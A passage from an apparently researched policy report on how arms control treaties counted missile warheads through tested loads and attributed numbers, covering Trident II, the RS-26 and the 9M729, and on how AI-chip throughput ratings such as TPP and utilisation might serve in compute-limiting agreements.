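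According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the floor was meant to prevent a state from getting an unrealistically low number by "significantly under-demonstrating" what a missile could carry. In modern designs, reentry vehicles make up about half the throw-weight, and fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism make up most of the rest. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its less efficient designs might use less than half for reentry vehicles, and it did not want the formula to count warheads those missiles could not carry.

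With the lower figure, the missile in the example has a minimum of eight warheads. At 50 percent, the minimum would be ten, a difference of 200 warheads for 100 missiles.

Article III.4 does not ban testing a large missile with few warheads. A state could fly the 4,100-kilogram missile with a single 200-kilogram reentry vehicle as often as it liked, but the floor meant the missile would still count as eight warheads. This removed most of the reward for a modest test programme.

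The treaty limited later tests and deployments to the attributed number of warheads, not the number already flown, which may even have encouraged tests with more warheads. A state whose missile was counted as carrying eight warheads could test and deploy it with eight, and would have had little reason to stop at one.

States still had some incentive to hide capability. If half the example missile's throw-weight can be used for reentry vehicles, it has room for ten, but it would count as carrying only eight if the state never tested it with more. The formula also used the lightest reentry vehicle that had flown, not the lightest that the state could make. If the lightest one flown weighed 400 kilograms, the minimum would fall to four. A state could then try to hide capability by testing heavy reentry vehicles instead of fewer of them, though it would have to rely on light ones it had never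 flown on that missile.

The floor also had an exception for missiles with a "front section of a fundamentally new design". A joint US–Soviet commission had to agree whether the floor applied to such a missile, and until it agreed, the missile counted at its tested number alone. Each side could have at most two such types. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the exception excluded any payload with the essential features of an existing design, any payload with its own mechanism for releasing reentry vehicles at one aim point after another, and any missile whose final stage released them that way. The other side also had to be able to verify from a distance that the design was new.

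Observers needed telemetry to estimate throw-weight, and START I largely banned encrypting it. The two sides determined a new missile's throw-weight for the treaty by its eighth test flight, and had to agree on a special procedure if its owner declared it deployed before then.

Negotiators could similarly count each accelerator at no less than a fixed percentage of its theoretical peak, even if its owner had demonstrated less. Judging by the missile formula, they would find it hard to agree on the percentage if one side's designs were less efficient than the other's.

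### Lowering a number after removing warheads

A fixed number per type becomes less accurate when an owner removes warheads. Article III.5 let each side lower the numbers for some existing types, a practice known as downloading, by no more than 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. The numbers for new types could not be lowered.

The limits came from worry about break-out. A missile cut from eight warheads to four can still carry eight, and its owner may have kept the other four in storage. If either side could have met the ceilings entirely by downloading, it could have kept far more missiles and later refilled them.

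The United States could remove its 1,250 warheads from Minuteman III and up to two other missile types, and the Soviet Union could remove its 1,250 from the SS-N-18 and up to two others. The additional types could account for at most 500 of the warheads removed, and no missile of those types could lose more than four.

The reentry vehicles sit on a platform at the top of the missile. If an owner lowered a type's warhead number by more than two, the treaty also required it to destroy that platform on each missile and install a new one. Trident II could go from eight warheads to six without this step, but not to five. For Minuteman III, any reduction required a new platform.

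The requirement was weaker than it sounds because the negotiators never defined the platform, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* acknowledges. A new platform could slow down reloading, but each side decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction.

Missiles of one type with different numbers could not share a land base, and submarine missiles with different numbers could not operate from bases on the same ocean. These rules presumably helped inspectors, who would know which number to expect at each base. Lowering the number for most types also limited new missiles. For example, a state that lowered an ICBM to six warheads could not give any new type of ICBM more than six. Lowering the number for Minuteman III or the SS-N-18 did not trigger this limit.

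The SS-N-18 was the only missile type whose warhead number was lowered before START I was signed. The 1987 list gave it seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms that held seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed in a letter that the Soviet Union no longer made the larger front ends, and that the new ones could not carry more than three reentry vehicles. The treaty counted each missile as carrying three warheads, but it also counted the four removed from each missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

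The Soviet Union could not lower the number of warheads counted for each SS-18 at all. START I allowed 154 of these heavy missiles and 1,540 warheads on them, or ten each. If the Soviet Union had been able to count each missile as carrying six, it would have freed 616 warheads under the overall ceiling for use on other missiles, while each SS-18 could still have carried ten.

### Counting actual loads under New START

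By the end of START I, the gap between attributed and real warhead numbers had grown large. Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist at the Brookings Institution, reports in *New START* (2010) that in July 2009 the United States counted as having more than 5,900 warheads but had deployed about 2,200. Russia counted as having almost 3,900, while most analysts put its real total at 2,600 to 2,700.

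Part of the gap arose because the United States had removed more warheads than START I let it deduct. Each Trident II missile still counted as carrying eight warheads, although most or all carried fewer. The treaty also counted launchers as loaded until their owner eliminated them. For example, the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) says that empty Peacekeeper silos still counted as deployed, as did 96 launch tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

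New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile type. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each missile counted as the number of reentry vehicles actually mounted on it. Missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of warheads, which suited the US Navy because it varied the number on its Trident IIs.

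Test data became less important because test records no longer determined the count. Each side promised unencrypted telemetry from no more than five missile tests a year, and American officials said they did not need even that to monitor the limits. Verification relied more on inspections, in which inspectors could check a missile's declared load and use radiation detectors to confirm that objects beside the reentry vehicles, such as decoys, were not nuclear.

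The negotiators agreed to keep an attributed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Neither side had nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so counting actual loads would have given an absurd total of zero.

Counting actual loads was more accurate but left the problem of break-out largely unsolved, as the Congressional Budget Office had predicted for any such count. The United States planned to meet the new ceiling mainly by removing warheads from missiles, and to store many of them at first. Pifer estimated that within months it could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads, almost twice the limit. He considered this a useful hedge against Russian cheating, though a Russian planner would have had reason to disagree. New START's main protection against break-out was a separate limit of 800 launchers and bombers, including empty launchers, which capped the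 number of places to put extra warheads.

An actual count also becomes less reliable if inspectors lose access. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 before they had resumed. A test record remains useful after inspections end, because an observer who has seen a missile release ten reentry vehicles still knows that it can release that many.

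New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five, so it expired in February 2026. The three-power declaration from Shenzhen that November included no plan for talks on a successor.

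## How the rule changed what was tested: Trident II and later missiles

In late 1987 American officials disagreed about whether to test the new submarine missile, Trident II, with a full load of twelve warheads. The first missiles to enter service would carry only eight. Under a tested-maximum rule, one such flight could have raised the count for every Trident II from eight warheads to twelve.

### Two versions of one missile

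The Navy wanted two versions of Trident II. One carried eight large reentry vehicles, each with a warhead of about 475 kilotons. The other used an adapter ring on the bus to fit twelve smaller vehicles, each with a warhead of about 100 kilotons. The Congressional Budget Office explained that the large warheads could destroy very hard targets, such as newer Soviet silos and deeply buried command centres. The small ones could destroy a larger number of softer targets, which made up most of the possible target list. They would also be cheap, because the Navy could take them off its older Trident I missiles.

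The eight-warhead version was due to enter service in 1989 and the twelve-warhead version in 1993 or 1994. The Navy planned 30 development flights across the two versions. The sixth, in September 1987, was the first to use the twelve-station bus, but it filled only ten stations, nine with reentry vehicles and one with an electronics pod. The eighth flight, due in November, would fill all twelve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks*, it would carry eleven reentry vehicles and a guidance package.

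The Soviet Union wanted to count every new missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with. The United States had neither accepted nor rejected this. If it accepted, and the November flight went ahead, even the version with large warheads would probably count as carrying twelve, although it could fit only eight.

### The dispute in Washington

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to fly the larger loads. The State Department opposed him, and the Navy reportedly did too, fearing it would lose up to a third of the submarines it hoped for. The White House approved both flights in August. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the arms control objections had not been strong enough to justify overruling Weinberger.

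Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, accused Weinberger of trying to "throw sand in the works" of the negotiations. Weinberger denied it and said he wanted to test the missile at its designed capacity, as he would any weapon. He also called the old counting rule "silly", because many missiles carried less than their heaviest tested load in order to fly farther and often more accurately. He thought treaties should count the warheads actually on each missile, as New START did 23 years later.

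Critics replied that the Navy had no need to fly twelve so early, six years before it planned to deploy them. But production had already begun, with 21 missiles in the 1987 budget and a request for 66 more in 1988, and the Navy's engineers wanted to find faults in both versions while they could still change the design cheaply.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Call It Off* argued that the Soviet Union would be justified in counting twelve warheads per missile after such a test. The four extra warheads per missile came to 1,920 across the planned fleet of 20 submarines with 24 missiles each.

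### Eighteen submarines or twelve

In November the Congressional Budget Office compared three options for Congress, without recommending one:

| Option | Flights of the twelve-warhead version | Deployed under a treaty | Number sought for Trident II | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue | Eight-warhead missiles only | 8 | The Soviet Union would probably resist |
| 2 | Continue | Both versions | 12 | Fewer submarines, and an overcount of American warheads |
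| 3 | Cancel | Eight-warhead missiles only | 8 | The Soviet Union might think the early flights were enough |

The United States had proposed a limit of 4,800 warheads on each side's ballistic missiles. The Congressional Budget Office took as an example an American decision to put 3,500 of them at sea. The number of submarines then depends on the attributed number:

3,500 ÷ (24 missiles × 8 warheads) = 18.2, or 18 submarines

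3,500 ÷ (24 missiles × 12 warheads) = 12.2, or 12 submarines

The United States had 36 missile submarines at the time, most of them older boats. A fleet of twelve would be split between two oceans, with one to three boats in port on each coast. Each boat would be a more valuable target, and the Soviet Union might put more effort into trailing or sabotaging it. The Navy could spread the same missiles over more submarines by building a smaller class, cutting a section out of the existing design or filling some launch tubes with concrete. All of these would cost money, and the Soviet Union would want to agree on detailed procedures for disabling tubes.

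Option 1 would keep the larger fleet, but only if the Soviet Union agreed to count each Trident II as carrying eight warheads after watching the United States fully test it with twelve. Inspections would not remove the risk of break-out. The United States would also be in an awkward negotiating position, because it wanted to count Trident II below its tested number and some Soviet missiles above theirs. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had deployed those missiles with more warheads than they had flown with.

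### Phantom warheads

Under option 2, each Trident II with eight large warheads would use up twelve of the American allowance. The Congressional Budget Office called the four missing ones "phantom" warheads, because the treaty would count them although they did not exist. It worked out the total for two possible American forces:

| | Force 1 | Force 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trident IIs carrying twelve | 108 | 78 |
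| Trident IIs carrying eight | 108 | 234 |
| Ballistic missile warheads counted | 4,798 | 4,798 |
| Ballistic missile warheads carried | 4,366 | 3,862 |
| Phantom warheads | 432 | 936 |

To estimate the phantoms' military effect, the Congressional Budget Office compared each force with an otherwise identical one in which real large warheads replaced the phantoms. It modeled both forces attacking lists of 500 to 5,000 targets. In one scenario, a Soviet attack had already destroyed every American missile in a silo and 30 percent of those on submarines and mobile launchers. In that case, the phantoms lowered the share of targets destroyed by at most ten percentage points. If the United States fired first, the reduction reached twelve points for Force 2 against 5,000 very hard targets. The difference was smaller for shorter target lists, and including bombers, which the model left out, would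 have reduced it further.

Force 2 usually did better than Force 1 against 5,000 targets after a Soviet attack, although it carried 504 fewer real warheads. This was because more of its warheads were at sea, where they were more likely to survive. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the phantom warheads would probably have little effect on deterrence. It considered the political problem larger, because a president would have to defend an "equal" ceiling that left the Soviet Union with more real warheads on its missiles.

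The United States could have avoided phantom warheads by deploying only the twelve-warhead version, but it would have lost the large warheads it wanted for very hard targets. Even so, counting every missile at its tested maximum can encourage the owner to fill every missile to that number, because carrying fewer warheads does not reduce the total counted against the ceiling.

### How many flights prove a capability

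Option 3 would work only if the Soviet Union believed that one or two flights were too few to make the twelve-warhead version reliable. The Congressional Budget Office saw reasonable arguments on both sides and said it could not settle the matter.

The Navy had long experience with submarine missiles and advanced computer models, so a few flights might be all it needed. But the September flight had used a development missile, which would differ in many small ways from the missiles that went to sea. Stopping after one or two flights would leave engineers no chance to study the data, change the bus and fly it again. By 1993 the results would be six years old. If the Navy cancelled the eighth flight, it would never have flown a full load.

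Cancelling would have caused little delay. The Navy flew a Trident II every four to six weeks, and it could still deploy the twelve-warhead version on schedule if it resumed work by 1990. If the treaty talks failed, however, carrying the small warheads eight to a missile instead of twelve would take 50 percent more missiles and submarines.

Congress could also have let the Navy keep flying the twelve-station bus with no more than eight reentry vehicles at a time. The Congressional Budget Office doubted that this would achieve much, because engineers could test every station in two flights by filling stations one to eight on the first and five to twelve on the second. After more such flights, with corrections between them and computer modelling to fill the gaps, the Navy could probably rely on a load of twelve that it had never flown. If Congress wanted to limit testing, the office suggested,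 it should consider banning flights of any bus designed for more than eight reentry vehicles.

This is a serious problem for a tested-maximum rule. The largest number released in any test would be eight, and SALT II's limit on rehearsed releases would not help, because the missile need not rehearse any extra ones. The rule is safe only if engineers cannot become confident in a full load by testing its parts, and better computer models make it easier for them to do so.

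### What the Navy flew afterwards

The eighth flight slipped to 10 December, the last day of the Washington summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the missile would not carry the maximum number of dummy warheads and that the date had nothing to do with the summit (*Navy Will Test Trident Missile*). The Navy then postponed the test, citing technical reasons. Administration officials admitted to the same newspaper that they did not want to launch the missile while Gorbachev was in town (*The Washington Summit*).

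The same report claimed that Trident II had never flown with more than eight warheads, but the Congressional Budget Office's account of the September flight and the newspaper's own reporting in October both put the number at nine.

The missile finally flew from Cape Canaveral on 11 December, but the Los Angeles Times' *Trident Test Is 'Flawless'* reported only that it carried an unknown number of dummy warheads. According to *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter in the 1988 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the test with twelve did not take place, because of its implications for START and for the size of the submarine fleet. The 1989 edition of the chapter counts nine more Trident II flights in 1988 but does not give their loads.

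By the time the eighth missile flew, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to count Trident II at eight, so the nine reentry vehicles flown in September did not change the count. The Soviet proposal still seems to have affected the test programme, even though the two leaders did not adopt it for this missile. The mere possibility that a full load would count made the Navy's flight politically difficult.

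Britain was buying the same missile, and SIPRI thought the agreed number would indirectly limit Britain to eight warheads per missile too. The British government disagreed, at least about the summit's ceiling on total warheads. A minister told Parliament that this ceiling applied only to the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1988). But Britain planned to build its own warheads and probably to use American designs for the reentry vehicles and bus, along with American flight data. If the United States never finished testing a load of twelve, Britain would have to pay for the remaining test flights itself or do without them.

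Doubts about how many reentry vehicles Trident II carried lasted for decades. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that the missile carried no more than eight and promised not to add any while START I was in force. Inspectors saw the front of the missile only under a hard cover, so the United States agreed to measure the height of the cover's top above the top of the third-stage motor. If the average of two measurements was within three centimetres of an agreed figure, the inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit of eight.

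### The RS-26 and the value of one long flight

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed at the same summit, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article VII.4 set a new ballistic missile's range at the longest distance it had flown in tests (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

A bigger test result would use up more of a state's allowance under START I, but under the INF Treaty it could make a missile legal. A missile that had flown 5,600 kilometres was an ICBM, which the treaty allowed, while one that had flown no farther than 5,400 kilometres was illegal. A state that wanted an intermediate-range missile could therefore try to build one that could barely exceed the treaty's upper limit, fly it past that limit once, and do the rest of its testing at intermediate range.

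Some Americans suspected Russia of doing this with the RS-26 (Rubezh) missile. After a failed first launch in 2011, it flew 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington*. Rehbein and Swegle (2025), in *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, put the distance at 5,700 kilometres and count four later flights, all of about 2,000 kilometres.

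The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that the RS-26 also carried different loads, with one warhead on the long flight and several on a short one. A heavier load shortens a missile's range, and Rehbein and Swegle doubt that the RS-26 could have reached 5,500 kilometres with more than one warhead. It might have been an ICBM only when it carried a single warhead, and an intermediate-range missile when it carried more. Under Article VII.4, only the distance the missile had flown counted, regardless of its load.

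Short flights alone are weak evidence of a violation. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013), a specialist website, pointed out that Russia was free to test an ICBM at shorter ranges. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the US Navy had flown a Trident II only 2,200 kilometres, and suggested that Russia used the shorter route to test payloads against missile defences. Rehbein and Swegle think Russia wanted to make the flights harder for foreign intelligence to observe. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires a plan to evade the treaty.

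The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Rubezh Ballistic Missile Disappears Off the Radar* reports that Russian experts also argued Russia gained nothing by declaring the RS-26 an ICBM, because it then had to count every one toward limits it had already accepted. If so, the long flight made the missile legal under one treaty but subject to limits under another.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017) described a way Russia might have kept the RS-26 out of both the INF Treaty and New START. New START treated a new missile as a prototype until its owner had launched more than 20 or deployed a launcher for it. A prototype's size, number of warheads and other characteristics were not yet fixed for the purposes of the treaty. Russia could perhaps have argued that the RS-26's range was not fixed either, so New START did not cover it, while also arguing that the INF Treaty did not cover it because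 it had flown more than 5,500 kilometres. However, the website guessed that the two governments had privately agreed the missile was an ICBM, since the Obama administration had left it out of its compliance report.

Russia never had to resolve the ambiguity. It planned to show the RS-26 to American inspectors in November 2015, as New START required for a new type, but cancelled the event and repeatedly postponed deployment. In 2018 it reportedly dropped the missile from its procurement plan to pay for another system. Rehbein and Swegle suggest that Russia may also have wanted to avoid a confrontation over the INF Treaty.

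A later event gave the suspicion some support. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an intermediate-range missile it called Oreshnik, and a Pentagon spokesperson said the design was based on the RS-26. Ukrainian intelligence linked it to a different missile, Kedr. Even if the Pentagon was right, the RS-26 was not necessarily an intermediate-range missile in 2012. Russia could have adapted the design for shorter ranges later, and the INF Treaty no longer banned such missiles after it ended in 2019.

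### The 9M729 and tests from two launchers

The INF Treaty, like SALT II, defined a cruise missile's range by its design rather than by how far it had flown. The United States still relied heavily on test evidence when it accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had tested its 9M729 missile (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He explained that the treaty let a state test a missile of any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could have looked legal on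 its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly to a banned range.

The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explained that once the missile had flown that far, Russia would break the treaty by putting it on a mobile launcher, however short its flights from there. In a later compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, the US accused Russia of trying to "covertly exploit a treaty exception".

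Russia denied breaking the treaty. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States had published its name, and then said the missile could not reach banned ranges. Russia put the maximum range at 480 kilometres, just inside the limit. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that the Russian foreign ministry promised to keep meeting its obligations and condemned American pressure.

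The two governments had already taken their complaints to the treaty's compliance commission in November 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher flights and kept asking for details to learn how the United States had detected them. His account is specific and probably right about the basic pattern, but he did not publish the intelligence behind it, so outsiders cannot check the distances. His claim that Russia designed the programme to disguise the missile is a further inference about its motives.

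### Four effects on testing

The clearest case of a cancelled test is the Trident II flight with twelve reentry vehicles. The United States gave up little by cancelling it, since it had just agreed to count the missile as carrying eight and could not expect to deploy twelve under a treaty. A state that badly needed the larger load might have flown the test anyway and accepted a higher warhead count for each missile under the ceiling.

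There is much less evidence that states hurried tests to beat a cut-off date. SALT II's cut-off date of 1 May 1979 gave both sides a reason to test heavy loads on their ICBMs before then, but that does not show that either did. Trident II is also a poor example. Its critics complained that the heavy flights came too early, but under the Soviet proposal an early flight with twelve warheads would have left the United States with fewer submarines.

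A state gains by testing high before the deadline if the tested number sets the most it may deploy, as it did for existing ICBMs in SALT II. If the tested number instead determines how much of a national ceiling each weapon uses up, the state gains by testing low or late. A ceiling on total computing power would create the same incentive to test low or late.

States can also design their tests to get the classification they want. The United States has made the most direct accusation of this, about Russia's 9M729 missile, but Russia disputes it. The RS-26's tests fit the pattern but also have ordinary technical explanations. Trident II would have been a third example if Congress had chosen to test its twelve-station bus with only eight warheads aboard. The Congressional Budget Office warned that this would expose the United States to the charge of deliberately testing below the missile's capability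 while it was encouraging the Soviet Union to test its own missiles fully.

Aspin accused Weinberger of wanting a test to raise the count and so obstruct an agreement, the only such allegation in these cases. The timing gave Aspin some grounds, as did opposition from the State Department and reportedly the Navy. But Weinberger's motive remains unproven. His explanation was plausible, the Navy's engineers had their own reasons for flying early, and the two leaders settled on a count of eight anyway. Still, because the Soviet Union proposed to count what it saw in tests, even a flight with a sound engineering purpose could look like an attempt to wreck the talks.

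## What demonstrated throughput would measure

Two observers who watch the same flight test should agree on how many reentry vehicles the missile released. They might not agree on how fast an accelerator is. Even in one number format, four different figures can describe the same chip:

- The theoretical peak is the rate with every arithmetic unit always busy.
- The published figure is the rate the maker prints in its brochure or data sheet.
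- The best single-operation rate is the highest speed anyone has measured on one large calculation, usually the multiplication of two big tables of numbers, called matrices.
- The sustained training rate is the average speed over a real training run, including the time the chip spends waiting.

Chip makers usually advertise the theoretical peak. Demonstrated throughput has to be measured in an actual run, and it could mean either the best rate on a single operation or the rate sustained during training. These two rates can differ by a factor of almost two.

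### Calculating the theoretical peak

The theoretical peak comes from the chip's design:

theoretical peak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

The industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. If a chip has 250,000 units that each do one step per clock tick, and its clock ticks two billion times a second, its peak is 250,000 × 2 × 2 billion, or 1,000 trillion operations per second.

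Designers group the units into cores. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of arithmetic on Huawei's Ascend 910A, gives that chip's peak as 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second across 32 cores, or 8 trillion per core. With a clock of one billion cycles per second, each core would have to complete 8,000 operations every cycle to reach that peak.

The maker knows all of these numbers, but an outsider has to find them out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could compare a chip with reference chips, or strip it layer by layer and scan the circuits. Inspectors would not rely on the maker's word alone, because the maker might be colluding with the state under inspection, especially if the company is based there.

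### Ratings that use the theoretical peak

US export controls rate chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Exporters add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip and count only dense arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

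The rule uses the highest rate that is theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest rate the maker claims. Regulators can therefore use the published figure without testing chips, and a maker that exaggerates its chip's speed also raises the chip's rating.

Theoretical ratings are much older than the current AI controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the United States replaced Composite Theoretical Performance with Adjusted Peak Performance. The change carried out a 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. States have therefore agreed on a formula for computer speed before, though only to control exports and not to limit the computers they owned.

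TPP is now used for more than deciding which chips need a licence. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that a 25 percent US tariff applies to certain chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, require exporters to add up the TPP of all the chips in each item, and include instructions for countries with a national TPP allocation. A treaty ceiling would require similar addition.

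A more recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires testing. Under it, exports to China can qualify for case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP is at or below the figure in the application, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch.

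A laboratory would have difficulty confirming a chip's maximum performance by running it. If the application gives a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and the laboratory measures 800 trillion, the chip might still reach 1,200 trillion with better software. The laboratory has to certify a maximum, but a timed run only shows that the chip can reach at least the measured speed. The rule sets qualifications for the laboratory but doesn't specify a test method, so the laboratory would probably need design information as well.

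### Theoretical peaks in proposed AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that uses TPP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824.

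The draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It measures a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips, so the limit of 16 H100s comes to 253,184 TPP. The draft calls this total "effective computing capacity", although it is a sum of theoretical peaks. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory.

Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider speed the most relevant difference between chips, and they chose the H100 as the unit because they consider it familiar. The limit is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be worth trying. At their theoretical peak, 16 H100s perform 15,824 trillion operations per second and would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the size above which the draft prohibits training. At half that speed they would need four years, so the theoretical rating is the more cautious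 one.

Other proposals set limits in operations per second. According to the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, Miotti and colleagues would regulate computing above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and prohibit it above 10<sup>19</sup>, while Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. About 101 H100s fit under the 10<sup>17</sup> threshold if it refers to theoretical peaks, and about 202 if it refers to a sustained rate of half the peak. If a treaty specifies only "operations per second", its parties could dispute which is meant.

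*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the US export criteria to decide which chips count as AI chips. It cautions that the United States had already revised those criteria once because changing products made AI chips hard to define.

Baker and colleagues use the theoretical peak together with an estimate of the sustained rate. Under one of their methods, inspectors check whether a company's declared work accounts for all the hours its chips were running:

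chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak that a chip achieves on a given task. Suppose a company declares a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on H100s. If inspectors assume 50 percent utilisation, they will accept that the run took about 562,000 chip-hours. If the company actually reached 60 percent, it needed only 468,000 and could have used the other 94,000, enough to run 1,000 chips for almost four days, for secret work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming high utilisation, even though this may leave an honest but inefficient company unable to account for all its hours.

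### Why chips fall short of the peak

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. *SGEMM-cube* divides peak speed by memory bandwidth to find how many operations a chip must perform on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. The H100 needs about 295, compared with 213 for the Ascend 910A and 153 for Nvidia's older A100.

Multiplying large matrices can meet this requirement because the chip uses each number many times. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations. With 16-bit numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes, so the chip performs at most *n*/3 operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs matrices with at least roughly 900 rows and columns.

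Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers uses each number in the matrix only once, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads from memory. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which would limit the chip to about 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of its peak. *Ascend to Science* (2026) found a similar contrast on two Huawei chips. The newer one, the Ascend 910C, reached 324 trillion operations per second when multiplying 16-bit matrices, but the two chips reached only 0.7 to 1.5 trillion when multiplying a matrix by a column using numbers longer than 16 bits.

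Training mixes efficient and inefficient work, and chips must wait for one another. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the kind of work, and that training runs commonly reach about 50 percent. At 50 percent, an H100 would perform roughly 495 trillion operations per second.

Even the sustained training rate depends on whether repeated calculations are counted. During training, chips often repeat calculations because this is faster than storing the earlier results and fetching them again. Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second performs 600 trillion, of which 100 trillion are repeats. Its utilisation is 60 percent if the repeats count and 50 percent if they do not. A rating based on training would need a rule on whether to count them.

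### Power and the numbers being multiplied

A chip's speed also depends on how much power it can draw. Baker and colleagues explain that when the clock speeds up, operations per second rise in proportion but power use rises non-linearly. If the chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it has to slow down. The weather can also have a small effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

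*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured the effect of power by running the same programs on groups of four chips at different power limits. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, performance rose by 75 percent on the H100 and more than tripled on Nvidia's H200 between the lowest and highest limits tested. AMD's MI300X still gained 4 percent in the last step up to its maximum of 750 watts.

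When their power limit was set below 400 watts, the AMD chips sometimes drew more than the limit. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the power, not just read the setting.

But power use alone is a poor guide to throughput. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that the H100 came close to its 700-watt limit even at moderate utilisation, while Intel's Gaudi 2 used less than its stated 600 watts. A chip that nears its power limit at moderate utilisation may be unable to keep every arithmetic unit busy at full clock speed, in which case no test could reach its theoretical peak.

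The values in the matrices matter too, though less than the number format. Baker and colleagues list the distribution of the numbers among the factors that affect power use. Transistors use much of their energy when they switch between 0 and 1, so repetitive data generally takes less power than random data. If power limits the chip's speed, repetitive data allows a faster clock. Two laboratories could then time the same operation on the same chip and get different results because they filled the matrices with different numbers.

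### Measured gaps between peak and achieved rates

Engineers usually find the best single-operation rate by timing a matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix with *M* rows and *K* columns by one with *K* rows and *N* columns takes 2*MNK* operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the throughput. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) uses the fastest program available for each multiplication and takes the median of that program's timings. A rating rule would have to specify whether the median or the fastest run counts.

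*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an independent test in which AMD's MI300X reached only about 620 trillion operations per second on a 16-bit format, less than half the 1,307 trillion AMD advertises. The survey attributes the gap to immature software and reports that the chip was slower in practice than the H100. If both chips ran the same test, the H100 must have exceeded 620 trillion, which is 63 percent of its own peak. These figures are secondhand, and AMD's software may have improved since.

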